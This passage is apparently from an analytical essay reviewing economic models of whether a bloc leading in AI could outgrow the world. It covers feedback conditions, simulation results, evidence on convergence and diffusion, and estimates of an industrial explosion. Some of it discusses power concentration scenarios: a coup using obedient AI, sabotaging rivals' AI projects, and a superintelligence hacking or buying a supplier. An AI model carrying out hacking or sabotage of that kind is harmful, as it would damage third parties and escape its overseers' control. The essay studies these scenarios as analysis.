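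Both terms on the right are negative, so their product is positive. Using AI generates experience, experience makes AI better, and better AI has more uses. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

When hardware is scarce, the loop breaks, because better technology can't put more AI to work than the hardware will run. The technology gap now depends on the hardware gap, and settles at (β/|λx|)Δh. But the leader's higher income can buy more hardware. With fast capital the income gap is Δx + Δh, so the hardware gap changes by

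μΔx + (λh + μ)Δh

each year. This balances when Δh = μΔx/(|λh| − μ). Going round the loop as before, the lead widens when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

This is the reinvestment condition, and Sytsma calls the result a hardware moat. The same inequality determines whether the lead is stable when capital adjusts slowly. Slow investment delays the widening of a lead but doesn't stop it.

Reinvestment is a much weaker loop than the flywheel, since ρ can be as high as 1 while μ never exceeds 0.1. It also needs a lasting technology lead. With β, μ and λh at the middle of their ranges, the condition holds only if |λx| is below about 0.14, so the technology gap must take at least about five years to halve. In his shorter essay, Sytsma argues that the moat can sustain itself even if technology spreads relatively freely, because the leader's income pays for infrastructure faster than rivals can respond. That is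 possible at the top of the ranges for β and μ. At the middle, a follower that halved the technology gap in less than five years would catch up despite the leader's spending on data centres.

The gaps in this model are logarithms, so each time a gap doubles, the ratio between the two blocs is squared. If the lead were widening, a leader that was 1.5 times as rich would become 2.25 times as rich, then about 5 times, then about 26 times, then more than 650 times, with the same interval between steps.

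### Four cases against the two conditions

Sytsma illustrates the model with four archetypes, each a set of parameter values that represents one view of how AI might develop. In a "scaling wall", AI stops improving much and leads decay quickly. An "intelligence explosion" has a positive λx. The "development flywheel" has fast decay in all three gaps but very strong learning and deployment feedback. The "stable gap" has moderate values throughout. The table shows the two conditions calculated with his numbers.

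| Archetype | Flywheel condition (βρ against λxλz) | Reinvestment condition (βμ against λx(λh + μ)) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: lead fades | 0.0005 against 0.060: lead fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: lead widens | 0.010 against 0.015: lead fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: lead widens | 0.09 against 0.02: lead widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01: lead widens | 0.015 against 0.005: lead widens |

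In the stable-gap case, only scarce hardware restrains the leader. With plentiful hardware, the log gap would double about every five years. But the leader's deployment soon outruns its hardware, and the reinvestment condition then applies and is not met. Despite the name, the gap shrinks with a half-life of about 32 years, so the lead looks permanent on a 20-year chart. If μ rose from 0.05 to about 0.065, well inside the range that Sytsma considers plausible, the lead would start to widen.

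Scarce hardware also slows the development flywheel, so the log gap would double about every four and a half years instead of every year. Sytsma emphasises that a bottleneck need not equalise the two blocs, and his algebra supports this. But for most parameter values, the bottleneck makes it harder for the leader to pull away.

The intelligence-explosion case sets μ at 0.15, above the range in his own simulations. At that level, extra income adds to the hardware gap faster than the gap decays, so hardware would make the blocs diverge even without a positive λx. The case therefore doesn't isolate the effect of self-improving AI.

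### What the simulations found

Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing each uncertain parameter at random from its range. The runs cover head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with both fast and slow capital. He counts a run as convergent if the equations bring the gap back towards zero, and marks it as extreme if the leader becomes 100 times as rich per head as the follower.

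| Head start | Fast capital: converge | Fast capital: 100-fold gap | Slow capital: converge | Slow capital: 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A 100-fold gap after 20 years, starting from parity, means that the leader outgrew the follower by about 26 percentage points a year. Sytsma notes that if the two populations were the same size and the leader put a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware each year. He treats the 100-fold threshold as a convenient marker and says that 80 or 120 would serve as well. Lowering it to 50 adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it, because a ratio that keeps squaring passes from 50 to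 100 very quickly.

In the remaining runs, 28 per cent on average, the lead widens without reaching 100-fold. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, although the leader ends the 20 years only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower on average, a smaller gap than many between rich countries today.

The longer head starts are already large leads. In the middle of the ranges, a two-year head start alone would give the leader a log gap of 1 in technology and another 1 in deployment and hardware. With fast capital, that makes the leader more than seven times as rich before any feedback takes effect. By the same calculation, a three-month head start makes the leader only 28 per cent richer, so the three-month rows are a fairer test of whether a modest lead can grow into dominance. Between 39 and 46 per cent of those runs still reach 100-fold.

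Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) have a positive λx. Another 80 depend on reinvestment in hardware, and two depend on the development flywheel. In his essay, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and about 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs take about three years.

### How much the assumptions decide

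The parameter λx is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so AI progress is assumed to reinforce itself in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. About 78 per cent of those runs reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500.

Any positive λx guarantees that the lead widens. Since λz is always negative and λh + μ is never above zero in the ranges sampled, a positive λx makes the right-hand side of both conditions zero or less, while the left-hand side is always positive. Every run that converges therefore comes from the three eighths of draws in which λx is negative. By arithmetic on the published ranges, about 86 per cent of those draws satisfy the flywheel condition and about 47 per cent satisfy the reinvestment condition. Hardware becomes scarce in most runs, so the reinvestment condition usually determines whether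 the lead widens. The 53 per cent of these draws that fail it make up 20 per cent of all draws, which is almost exactly the share of runs that converge. That share barely changes between the rows of the table because it depends on the sampled ranges.

The same arithmetic explains why the flywheel hardly ever produces a 100-fold gap by itself. Its condition is easy to satisfy, but hardware almost never stays plentiful while the leader's use of AI races ahead. With β, μ and λh at the middle of their ranges, and λx at −0.15, the reinvestment condition comes out at 0.026 against 0.028. Without self-reinforcing AI progress, the middle of Sytsma's ranges is almost exactly on the line between a lead that widens and one that fades.

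Sytsma concludes in the essay that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". Whether that is right depends on whether a positive λx, meaning self-reinforcing AI progress, is exceptional. If its probability were one in four and the rest of the model stayed the same, the share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap would fall from 51 per cent to about 24 per cent. At one in ten, the share would be about 13 per cent. The robustness checks he describes vary the capital share, the depreciation rate and the 100-fold threshold, each of which makes little difference, but changing the range of λx would make a large difference.

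Sytsma says the top of that range has no historical precedent. To get that figure, he starts with an estimate by Daniel Eth and Davidson that AI software improves enough to double effective computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in log terms. He assumes that only the leader automates its AI research and that this makes its software progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy its advances. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

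This step has a problem. The calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away while it alone has automated research. In the three equations, a steady push like this belongs with φ, which stops when the leader's head start runs out. But λx multiplies the gap, so its effect grows with the lead and never stops. The two versions agree only when Δx is 1, when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A steady push of 0.5 a year would still produce a 100-fold gap in about nine years if it lasted that long, so the practical question is how soon the follower automates its own research.

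*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this more directly, although its subject is treaties to pause AI. It tracks the follower's own progress, not only the gap. The follower's research speeds up as its AI improves, and it also absorbs a fixed fraction of the leader's lead each month. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from this diffusion. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to absorb as the gap closes. With as much computing power as the leader, it would take 4.4 months. These numbers come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and from Gan's own assumptions, so they are not evidence about real countries. Sytsma's single λx can't represent the follower's own progress, because it gives a gap of a given size the same pull whether the follower's AI is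 primitive or nearly able to do its own research.

The best recent evidence suggests that AI progress doesn't yet reinforce itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when better AI would be enough to speed up AI progress with no increase in researchers or computing power. They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. They take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown roughly threefold a year. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding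 agents appeared.

If Cunningham and colleagues are right, λx is negative today even before counting any copying by the follower, because a bloc's own growth would slow as its algorithms improved. But they call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and it rests partly on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. They also report that the return has been rising. Their result doesn't rule out a positive λx within a few years, which is when the model is meant to apply.

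They also describe a case that would weaken the model in a different way. AI might become much better at the narrow, easily checked work of improving algorithms but not at the rest of what an economy does. Research would speed up while output did not. In Sytsma's equations, the technology gap directly affects income, so a leader in AI research always becomes rich from it.

Cunningham and colleagues agree with Sytsma about the reinvestment mechanism and say AI firms are already in this loop. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one inside AI research. They also note that most of AI companies' spending still comes from investors rather than revenue. A loop that depends on investors' expectations could run faster than μ implies, or stop if those expectations changed.

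### Intervening after the lead has opened

Sytsma also tests whether a follower that has fallen well behind could still prevent a 100-fold gap. He takes the runs that reach that gap and changes the parameters from the moment the leader first becomes five times as rich. One change, full-stack denial, represents controls on advanced chips and curbs on the supplies the leader needs to build more infrastructure. Another, ecosystem containment, represents technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platforms that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

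| Policy from the five-fold gap onwards | 100-fold gap avoided, self-reinforcing AI progress | 100-fold gap avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial delays the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years in the self-reinforcing runs that still reach it, and by 6.9 years in the others. Sytsma infers that policy can't do much once AI progress reinforces itself, but this result follows largely from how weak he makes the policy. Strong denial cuts learning by doing and reinvestment by 30 per cent each, but it lowers λx by only 0.06. In the self-reinforcing runs λx can be as high as 0.5, so a cut of that size removes the self-reinforcement for only about an eighth of the positive values. To really slow the leader's AI research, a policy would have to lower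 λx by much more, and nobody knows whether a follower could do that.

The 92.8 per cent is encouraging for followers, but it rests on only about 80 runs.

He also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This is reasonable for self-reinforcing runs, where strong denial prevents about 25 per cent of extreme outcomes if the follower starts early and 11.5 per cent if it waits for the five-fold gap. In the other runs, force seems to matter more than timing. Strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at the five-fold gap, moving from weak to strong denial triples the share of extreme outcomes avoided.

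In the model, the follower can impose these policies indefinitely at no cost, and the leader never retaliates. In practice, a country with a fifth of the leader's income per head could deny the leader hardware only if it controlled something the leader couldn't make or buy elsewhere.

### What the model leaves out

In an appendix, Sytsma drops the assumption that AI and human labour are perfect substitutes. The deployment gap then has a smaller effect while human labour still matters. If AI and human workers contributed equally, for example, the effect of a small increase in deployment would be half as large. As AI takes over more of the work, this reduction disappears and the original result returns. But the appendix covers only elasticities of substitution above 1. When the elasticity is below 1, the case that worries Benjamin Jones, the reduction grows as AI spreads, until more deployment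 adds nothing. The leader could then pull away only through the technology gap, and the same bottlenecks would probably limit that too.

The equations are also linear, so a follower that is 50 times poorer catches up at the same proportional rate as one that is 10 per cent poorer. Sytsma suggests that imitation might speed up as the gap grows, because there is more to copy. Leads would then widen in fewer cases, and any that did would level off at a very large but finite size. He also notes that learning from deployment might strengthen as AI improves, which would have the opposite effect. The model leaves out sudden breakthroughs by either side that could reverse the lead.

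The model also leaves out many ways people might respond to a lead. The two blocs don't trade in goods, though Sytsma notes that if the leader exported AI-intensive products, both might gain and the follower might have less reason to build its own. Savings rates are fixed, and nobody migrates to the richer bloc. There are no third countries, so a follower can't gain allies and a leader with a narrow majority can't lose them. There are also no governments, except in the runs where Sytsma imposes a policy, so voters in the leading bloc can't oppose automation and the trailing bloc can't threaten war. Finally, the model assumes that AI systems always do what their operators want.

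## Whether followers would catch up

Sytsma's results depend heavily on how quickly he assumes a follower copies the leader's technology. Economists have disagreed about much the same question since the 1950s, mostly while trying to explain why some poor countries become rich and others don't. Their evidence comes from economies that run on human labour, so it applies to a contest over AI only by analogy.

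### Two theories of growth

Robert Solow's 1956 growth model implies that poor countries should grow faster than rich ones, because an extra machine adds more to output where workers have few of them. In Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin's 1997 model, poor countries can also catch up because copying an idea costs less than discovering it. A follower grows faster than the leader while many uncopied ideas remain, and slows down as the easy ones run out.

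Paul Romer's 1986 model implies the opposite. In it, knowledge brings increasing returns, so growth can accelerate, and large countries may always grow faster than small ones. Davidson's equation, in which an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, is of the same kind.

Either theory can be right, depending on whether knowledge crosses borders. If everyone soon learns what the leader knows, the whole world shares the increasing returns, and being big gives a country no special advantage. If the leader can keep its knowledge at home, it alone gets the returns.

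### What happened to poor countries

For a long time the evidence seemed to support Romer. Lant Pritchett calculated that the ratio between incomes in the richest and poorest countries grew fivefold from 1870 to 1990. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Mali got some of the benefits of industrialisation, but so late that the gap is still five times wider than in 1800.

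The pattern then seemed to change. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) compared countries' income per head with their growth over the following ten years. The gaps widened by 0.5 per cent a year between 1985 and 1995, but narrowed by 0.7 per cent a year between 2005 and 2015, a pace that would halve them in about a century. Economists had long found faster convergence among countries with similar schooling, policies and institutions, at about 2 per cent a year, which halves a gap in 35 years.

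Kremer and colleagues think poor countries started catching up partly because they became more like rich ones. Of the 20 measures they could compare over time, 17 converged, including measures of schooling and government. But the leaders also slowed down. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s and has grown slowest since. Imam's *Convergence from Above* (2026) puts more weight on this slowdown. It argues that a gap can narrow because a rich country falls back towards its own long-run path, for instance after a banking crisis or after losing its place at the technological frontier. That kind of convergence would not help countries trying to keep up with an AI leader that stayed at the frontier.

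Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina (2022) dispute the whole finding in *Comment*, arguing that the comparison ignores lasting differences between countries, many of them unmeasured. They add country fixed effects, which in practice give each country its own long-run level of income. With these included, 88 per cent of countries show convergence, and the apparent change over the decades comes entirely from a shifting statistical bias.

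However, a country that converges in this sense is approaching its own long-run path, which may lie far below America's. Kremer and colleagues answer that the fixed effects absorb exactly the differences they want to study, and that fixed effects estimated separately for each decade have converged since the 1990s. Their simpler measure seems more useful for comparing the sizes of economies, because it records whether gaps shrink, whatever the reason. *Growing Pains?*, another comment on the paper, points out that convergence between countries came with rising inequality inside them. That inequality matters a great deal to poor people, but it doesn't change any country's share of world output.

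The evidence that poorer countries are catching up may already be out of date. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, also found slow catch-up since the mid-1990s and attributed it mainly to faster growth in developing countries. By January 2026 Patel and colleagues had published *We Were Wrong About Convergence*. That month the World Bank (2026) reported that about one in four developing economies was still poorer per head than in 2019. In June its *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) estimated that developing economies outside China and India were on course to lose nearly a decade of convergence. Researchers at Manchester's Global Development Institute find that countries diverged from 1990 to 2024, excluding China and India. Mendez (2026), in *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*, estimates that countries have converged since 2000 at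 0.36 per cent a year, a rate that would take 190 years to halve the gap.

These studies mostly count every country equally, but in a contest for world dominance China matters far more than Malawi. Basis Point Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling* puts China's income per head, adjusted for prices, at 29.2 per cent of the American level in 2021 and 33.5 per cent in 2026. In logarithms, the gap shrank by about 2.4 per cent a year, a rate that would halve it in roughly 30 years. In the middle of Sytsma's ranges, a follower has to halve the technology gap in less than about five years to stop the leader pulling away. The comparison is rough, because income also depends on capital and institutions, and a firm can copy a machine long before its country grows rich from using it.

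### Selling the technology abroad

Davidson considers the diffusion of technology the best objection to his own argument, and in his Forethought piece he lists several ways it can happen. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting methods developed elsewhere. Spies and hackers are hard to stop. Foreign buyers can take apart a chip, a phone or a robot and learn from it. When a company sells access to an AI model, customers can train their own models on its outputs, a technique known as distillation.

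A leader's announcement can sometimes be enough to help followers catch up. When OpenAI presented its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of the model's performance against the computing power it used while answering. Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

His main argument is about trade. If American companies developed AGI first, they would have abundant cognitive labour. That labour is worth most when combined with manual workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might therefore tell workers in a German factory how to use their existing machines to build better robots. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there, so each generation would start out as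 widely spread as the last.

If the American government banned such sales, its AI companies might lose the business to Chinese competitors. Davidson adds that many Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer, including themselves. He can imagine a government imposing a ban after a coup, if a small group used obedient AI to run the state and the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would act together to outgrow authoritarian countries. American companies might also instruct their AI systems not to help foreign customers copy anything. Davidson leaves open whether that would work and whether American firms might end up owning the foreign factories.

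His argument is strongest early on, while robots are scarce and existing factories are valuable. Later, a leader with enough robots could build new factories at home and would need Germany's less. The early start's value to Germany then depends on how fast the new factories multiply.

### Copying at human speed

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo had already argued that diffusion might be too slow. He imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Research would speed up, but leaks and spying would barely speed up because they would still depend on people in companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. In a world moving ten times as fast, a four-year delay would be like one of 40 years.

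He also expected the leading companies to keep their discoveries secret. In his simple model, each project can use its own secrets and everything others have published, so the project with the most secrets is ahead even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more. That project would not need to sell products for several years if investors or a government kept funding it.

Britain's early industrial history is an awkward example for Kokotajlo, as he acknowledges. The country passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that an entire economy is much leakier than an AI project. That is probably true, but a country or company would need an entire economy to outgrow the world. Technology kept secret in a laboratory produces no robots, and once thousands of firms use it, it is about as exposed as the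 British inventions were.

He later found that he had mistakenly measured the lead in ideas at some points in his 2019 argument and in years at others. Suppose a leader has 1,000 ideas that nobody else has, and the rest of the world discovers 1,000 a year. The leader is a year ahead. If the rest of the world speeds up tenfold, the same 1,000 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead, and it needs ten times as many secrets to stay a year ahead. It could keep that lead if it relied on its own research and that research also sped up tenfold. But if it got nine tenths of its ideas from published work, its lead in years would shrink sharply as the world sped up.

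In a public exchange with Davidson in 2025, Kokotajlo stood by his point about human speed. If the leader's economy ran at 100 times the normal pace, he said, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a new product apart, work out how it was made and start producing it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected most leaks to stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and rivals would have nobody to bribe or hire. Preventing leaks by AI systems would be easier than preventing leaks by a whole industry of people, provided the systems did what their owner wanted.

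Davidson asked why inventing should speed up more than copying. A copier with the same AI starts with a finished product or a published demonstration, which ought to make its job easier. He also doubted that spies and hackers do much to spread technology, and thought that selling o1 and publishing about it had probably done more.

Kokotajlo and Davidson had been picturing different situations. Kokotajlo meant a world in which one country has superintelligence and everyone else has either human engineers or much weaker AI. Davidson had assumed that Europeans could use American AI, and Chinese AI that was somewhat worse. He accepted that being six months behind could matter enormously during a rapid intelligence explosion. He thought the leader's advantage might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who were also much cleverer and thought four times as fast. Germany would then probably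 be too slow if it had to reverse-engineer American products with Chinese AI. It could do better with American AI, but only if American companies were willing to rent it out for copying American products.

### If AI levels off before industry does

Their remaining disagreement was largely about timing. Davidson expects the intelligence explosion to fizzle out at some point, after which German firms would have AI about as good as anyone's. If factories and robots still had many years of fast growth ahead, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the intelligence and industrial explosions to overlap. He thinks that by the time a rival had closed a six-month gap, the leader would own more than half of the machinery useful for further growth, and could then cut the others off and outgrow them.

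Davidson agreed that this would be enough and doubted only that industry could grow so fast so soon. The table shows how fast it would have to grow, assuming the leader starts with 25 per cent of world output, used here as a stand-in for useful machinery, and grows alone for six months.

| Doubling time of the leader's output | Leader's share after six months |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 28% |
| 1 year | 32% |
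| 6 months | 40% |
| 3 months | 57% |
| 1 month | 96% |

To pass half of world output before the follower's AI caught up, the leader would have to double its output about every 3.8 months. Doubling every year, far faster than any growth in history, would raise its share by only seven percentage points in that time. Davidson thought it hard to know whether doubling times could fall below three months within a few months of the intelligence explosion. He considered such fast growth more plausible if AI took longer to arrive, since robotics would have more time to improve beforehand.

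Kokotajlo went further and suggested that even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or embargoed it. Israel produces about 0.5 per cent of world output, so reaching half of world output in six months would take nearly eight doublings, or one every 24 days. He said that such a country would eventually have to conquer territory or claim resources in space to stop the rest of the world from catching up. A small country that led through economic growth would therefore end up relying on another kind of dominance.

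Davidson also pointed out that established companies have bargaining power. An AI company that wanted ASML's help with chipmaking machines might have to give it a large share of the proceeds, because ASML could wait six months and deal with the company in second place. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligence could avoid this, for example by buying ASML, hacking it or hiring away its suppliers. Davidson replied that much of what ASML knows is in people's heads or on computers without an internet connection, and that starting again with its suppliers would take many months. If so, the delay could use up most of a six-month lead. Davidson considered Kokotajlo's strongest argument to be that the leader would be much safer if it could sabotage its rivals' AI projects and remain the only supplier for years.

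### A ten-year delay

Poorer countries might lag by much more than six months. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) models the effects of a ten-year delay on low- and middle-income countries, excluding China, which he groups with the rich countries at the frontier.

His economy consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and machines do a fraction f of them. Output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1−f)

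where K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is their productivity. Labour limits growth until f reaches 1, when output becomes proportional to capital.

A firm automates a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machines become steadily cheaper everywhere, but a poor country reaches the crossing point later. Its firms pay more for finance and imported equipment and may lack reliable power or engineers, while the workers whom the machines would replace are cheap. If the cost of machines halves every h years, the delay is

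D = h × log₂(R)

where R is how much less favourable the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poorer country. A tenfold disadvantage and a three-year halving time give a delay of about ten years.

Growth at the frontier starts at 2 per cent a year and rises along an S-shaped curve to 18 per cent over 15 years of automation. The poorer country gets the same boost ten years later. From year 25 onwards it grows as fast as it would have without the delay, but by then it has missed the equivalent of ten years of the full boost of 16 percentage points a year. People there are richer than before AI, but have only about a fifth (1/e^1.6) of the income they would have had without the delay.

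In his formula, e^(boost × delay), the final gap depends on the size of the boost and the length of the delay. The length of the automation period affects only how soon the gap reaches its full size.

| Assumption changed | Income without delay ÷ income with delay |
|---|---|
| None (18% growth, ten-year delay) | 4.95 |
| Five-year delay | 2.2 |
| Twenty-year delay | 24.5 |
| Machines take over only 75% of the tasks people now do | 2.7 |
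| Machines take over only half of them | 1.8 |
| 10% growth under full automation | 2.2 |
| 30% growth under full automation | 16.4 |

Latham-Proença takes the 18 per cent from a numerical example by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which society invests 56 per cent of its output. He says he has no useful estimate of how many tasks machines will take over, so he assumes they take over all of them and also shows what happens if they take over fewer. The model leaves out trade, migration, capital flows and politics.

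The countries facing this delay have about 5.4 billion people and an average income of $4,200, so they produce roughly a fifth of world output. He assumes that without AI they would grow slightly faster than the frontier, which offsets a little of the delay. Even so, the ratio between frontier incomes and theirs grows about 4.4-fold in 25 years. If populations grew equally fast, their share of world output would fall to about 5 per cent. That would make most of humanity economically marginal, but it wouldn't make any single country dominant, because the United States, Europe and China would all be in the leading group.

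His formula gives a much smaller gap between close rivals. With a boost of 16 percentage points, the leader's lead over a country two years behind would grow by a factor of 1.38, and its lead over a country six months behind by a factor of 1.08. These increases are small only because growth levels off at 18 per cent in his central case.

His model stops at year 25. After that, the gap would persist if growth stayed at 18 per cent and close if the AI boost faded. It would also close if the poorer countries outgrew the frontier, which he thinks would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free.

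Assuming a fixed delay may be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many countries still haven't fully adopted earlier technologies, including electricity and the effective use of computers. The few countries that reached the frontier started by exporting goods made by low-paid workers, then reinvested the earnings. AI might close that route by doing the low-paid work itself. Latham-Proença accepts that poorer countries might get a smaller boost as well as a later one, which would widen the gap.

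### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

In an interview for Forethought's podcast, Philip Trammell discusses why automation could end catch-up growth between rich and poor countries altogether, not just delay it. In Solow's theory, investors gain by building factories in a poor country because workers there have so few machines. If machines no longer need workers, that reason to invest there disappears.

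Latham-Proença's production function can show how quickly the extra return on investing in a poorer country shrinks as automation advances. Suppose two countries have automated the same share of tasks, but one has a tenth as much capital per worker. When machines do a third of the tasks, an extra machine earns about 4.6 times as much in the poorer country. When they do nine tenths, it earns only 26 per cent more, and under full automation it earns the same in both. Investors would then choose between the countries on other grounds, such as sunshine, minerals, taxes or political risk, and on most of these a poor country has no automatic advantage.

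Barro and Sala-i-Martin expect followers to catch up because copying an idea is cheaper than discovering it, and this would presumably still be true under automation. The argument that automation would hinder catching up therefore applies much more to countries that rely on cheap labour and foreign investment than to China, which can build its own machines and mostly needs knowledge. In a contest between major powers, catching up would still depend mainly on how well the leader can keep its knowledge secret.

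### How fast technology has spread so far

The best long-run measurements of diffusion are by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who estimated when 25 major technologies reached each of 139 countries. Latham-Proença bases his ten-year delay mainly on their results. The table gives the number of years from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country.

| Technology | Average | Fast adopters (10th percentile) | Slow adopters (90th percentile) |
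|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Personal computers | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| Mobile phones | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| All 25 technologies | 42 | 8 | 82 |

For the three digital technologies, slow adopters were only six to eight years behind fast ones. But a technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. Once a technology had arrived, countries outside the West used it on average 47 per cent as intensively as Western countries. Arrival times converged over two centuries, while differences in use widened. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to these differences in use.

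AI seems to be following the same pattern. An IMF analysis of activity on Windows computers, which Latham-Proença cites, found that people in poorer countries already use large language models substantially less, even though someone in Benin can open a leading chatbot as easily as someone in Boston. The analysis measures individual use, so it probably understates the gap in automated production, which also needs machinery, power and skilled managers. However, if AI offered far greater rewards than tractors or telephones did, countries that lacked only the incentive might adopt it sooner, though this would do little for those short of electricity or foreign currency.

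The delay has been much shorter between countries that can train advanced models themselves. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Davidson says DeepSeek built R1 by copying American training techniques and improving on them. That four-month gap is shorter than the six-month lead that he and Kokotajlo debated. But this is a single case from a period when companies published and sold their best work, which Kokotajlo expects them to stop doing.

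R1 also appeared more than two years after October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls did not stop a Chinese company from learning how to build such a model. This one example can't show how much sooner DeepSeek might have built R1, or how much better the model might have been, with unrestricted access to chips. Chip controls limit how many copies of a model a country can run and how large an experiment it can attempt, and both would matter much more in an economy where AI did most of the work.

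Latham-Proença's delay formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of export controls. If they doubled the follower's cost of automation, its delay would grow by the time machine costs take to halve, which is three years in his central case. With an AI boost of 16 points, this would eventually make the follower's income about 38 per cent lower than it would otherwise be. If machine costs halved every year, the same controls would add only one year and reduce its income by about 15 per cent. These effects are substantial but far too small to let the leader outgrow the world. They would also last only until the follower could make comparable chips, and Davidson expects China to learn from the innovations of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as it builds its own industry.

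Controls on AGI itself would be a stronger barrier than controls on chips, and Davidson thinks they might be enough for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries. But the United States might not outgrow its allies. American AI companies could still sell to German factories, for example, and robots would then multiply in Germany as well as in the United States.

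## Industrial capacity as a limit on what intelligence can win

If the United States kept its best AI at home, it would still have to turn that AI's designs into goods. A better drone design is little use without motors, batteries, magnets, electricity and the machine tools that shape the parts. Suppose one country's industry produces 100 units and its AI raises that tenfold, to 1,000. A country whose industry produces 250 units, with weaker AI that raises output fivefold, ends up with 1,250.

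Davidson's equation leaves out industrial capacity because it treats all output as interchangeable. A country that mostly sells software, medical care and legal advice can have a very large GDP but make little of the equipment used to produce other goods.

### From managed workers to self-building factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar call a rough research note, estimates how fast physical production could grow once AI can do people's work. They expect an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion because physical jobs are more varied than AI research and less thoroughly recorded than office work. They also expect it to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it is trained, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even if it already had a perfect one.

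At first, people would still do the manual work and AI would manage them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise each of them, and AI would also reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the total gain by multiplying three factors. They allow a factor of 2 for bringing all workers up to the level of the best in their firm, who produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. They allow 3 for firms, because the best are about three times as productive as the average. The last factor is 2, because office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would move into manual work, which could double the workforce. The product is 12, and they settle on "about 10X".

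This is probably too high. The gains overlap, since the best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers. More and better workers also need machines to work with. If the whole twelvefold gain came from labour and the stock of machines stayed the same, then on the textbook assumption that capital earns a third of income, output would rise only about fivefold. Whatever the right factor is, it multiplies the factories and manual workers a country already has.

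Robots would then take over the manual work, and robot factories would build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the stock of machines would take to double by comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take about two years to produce as much as its capital is worth. That ignores labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of new capital, but they think that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They then assume that AI management would speed production up by two to four times, which brings the doubling time down to a year or less. The estimate depends heavily on this last assumption, without which it would be about two years.

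Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, at great expense. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to a year or less. They put less weight on this method.

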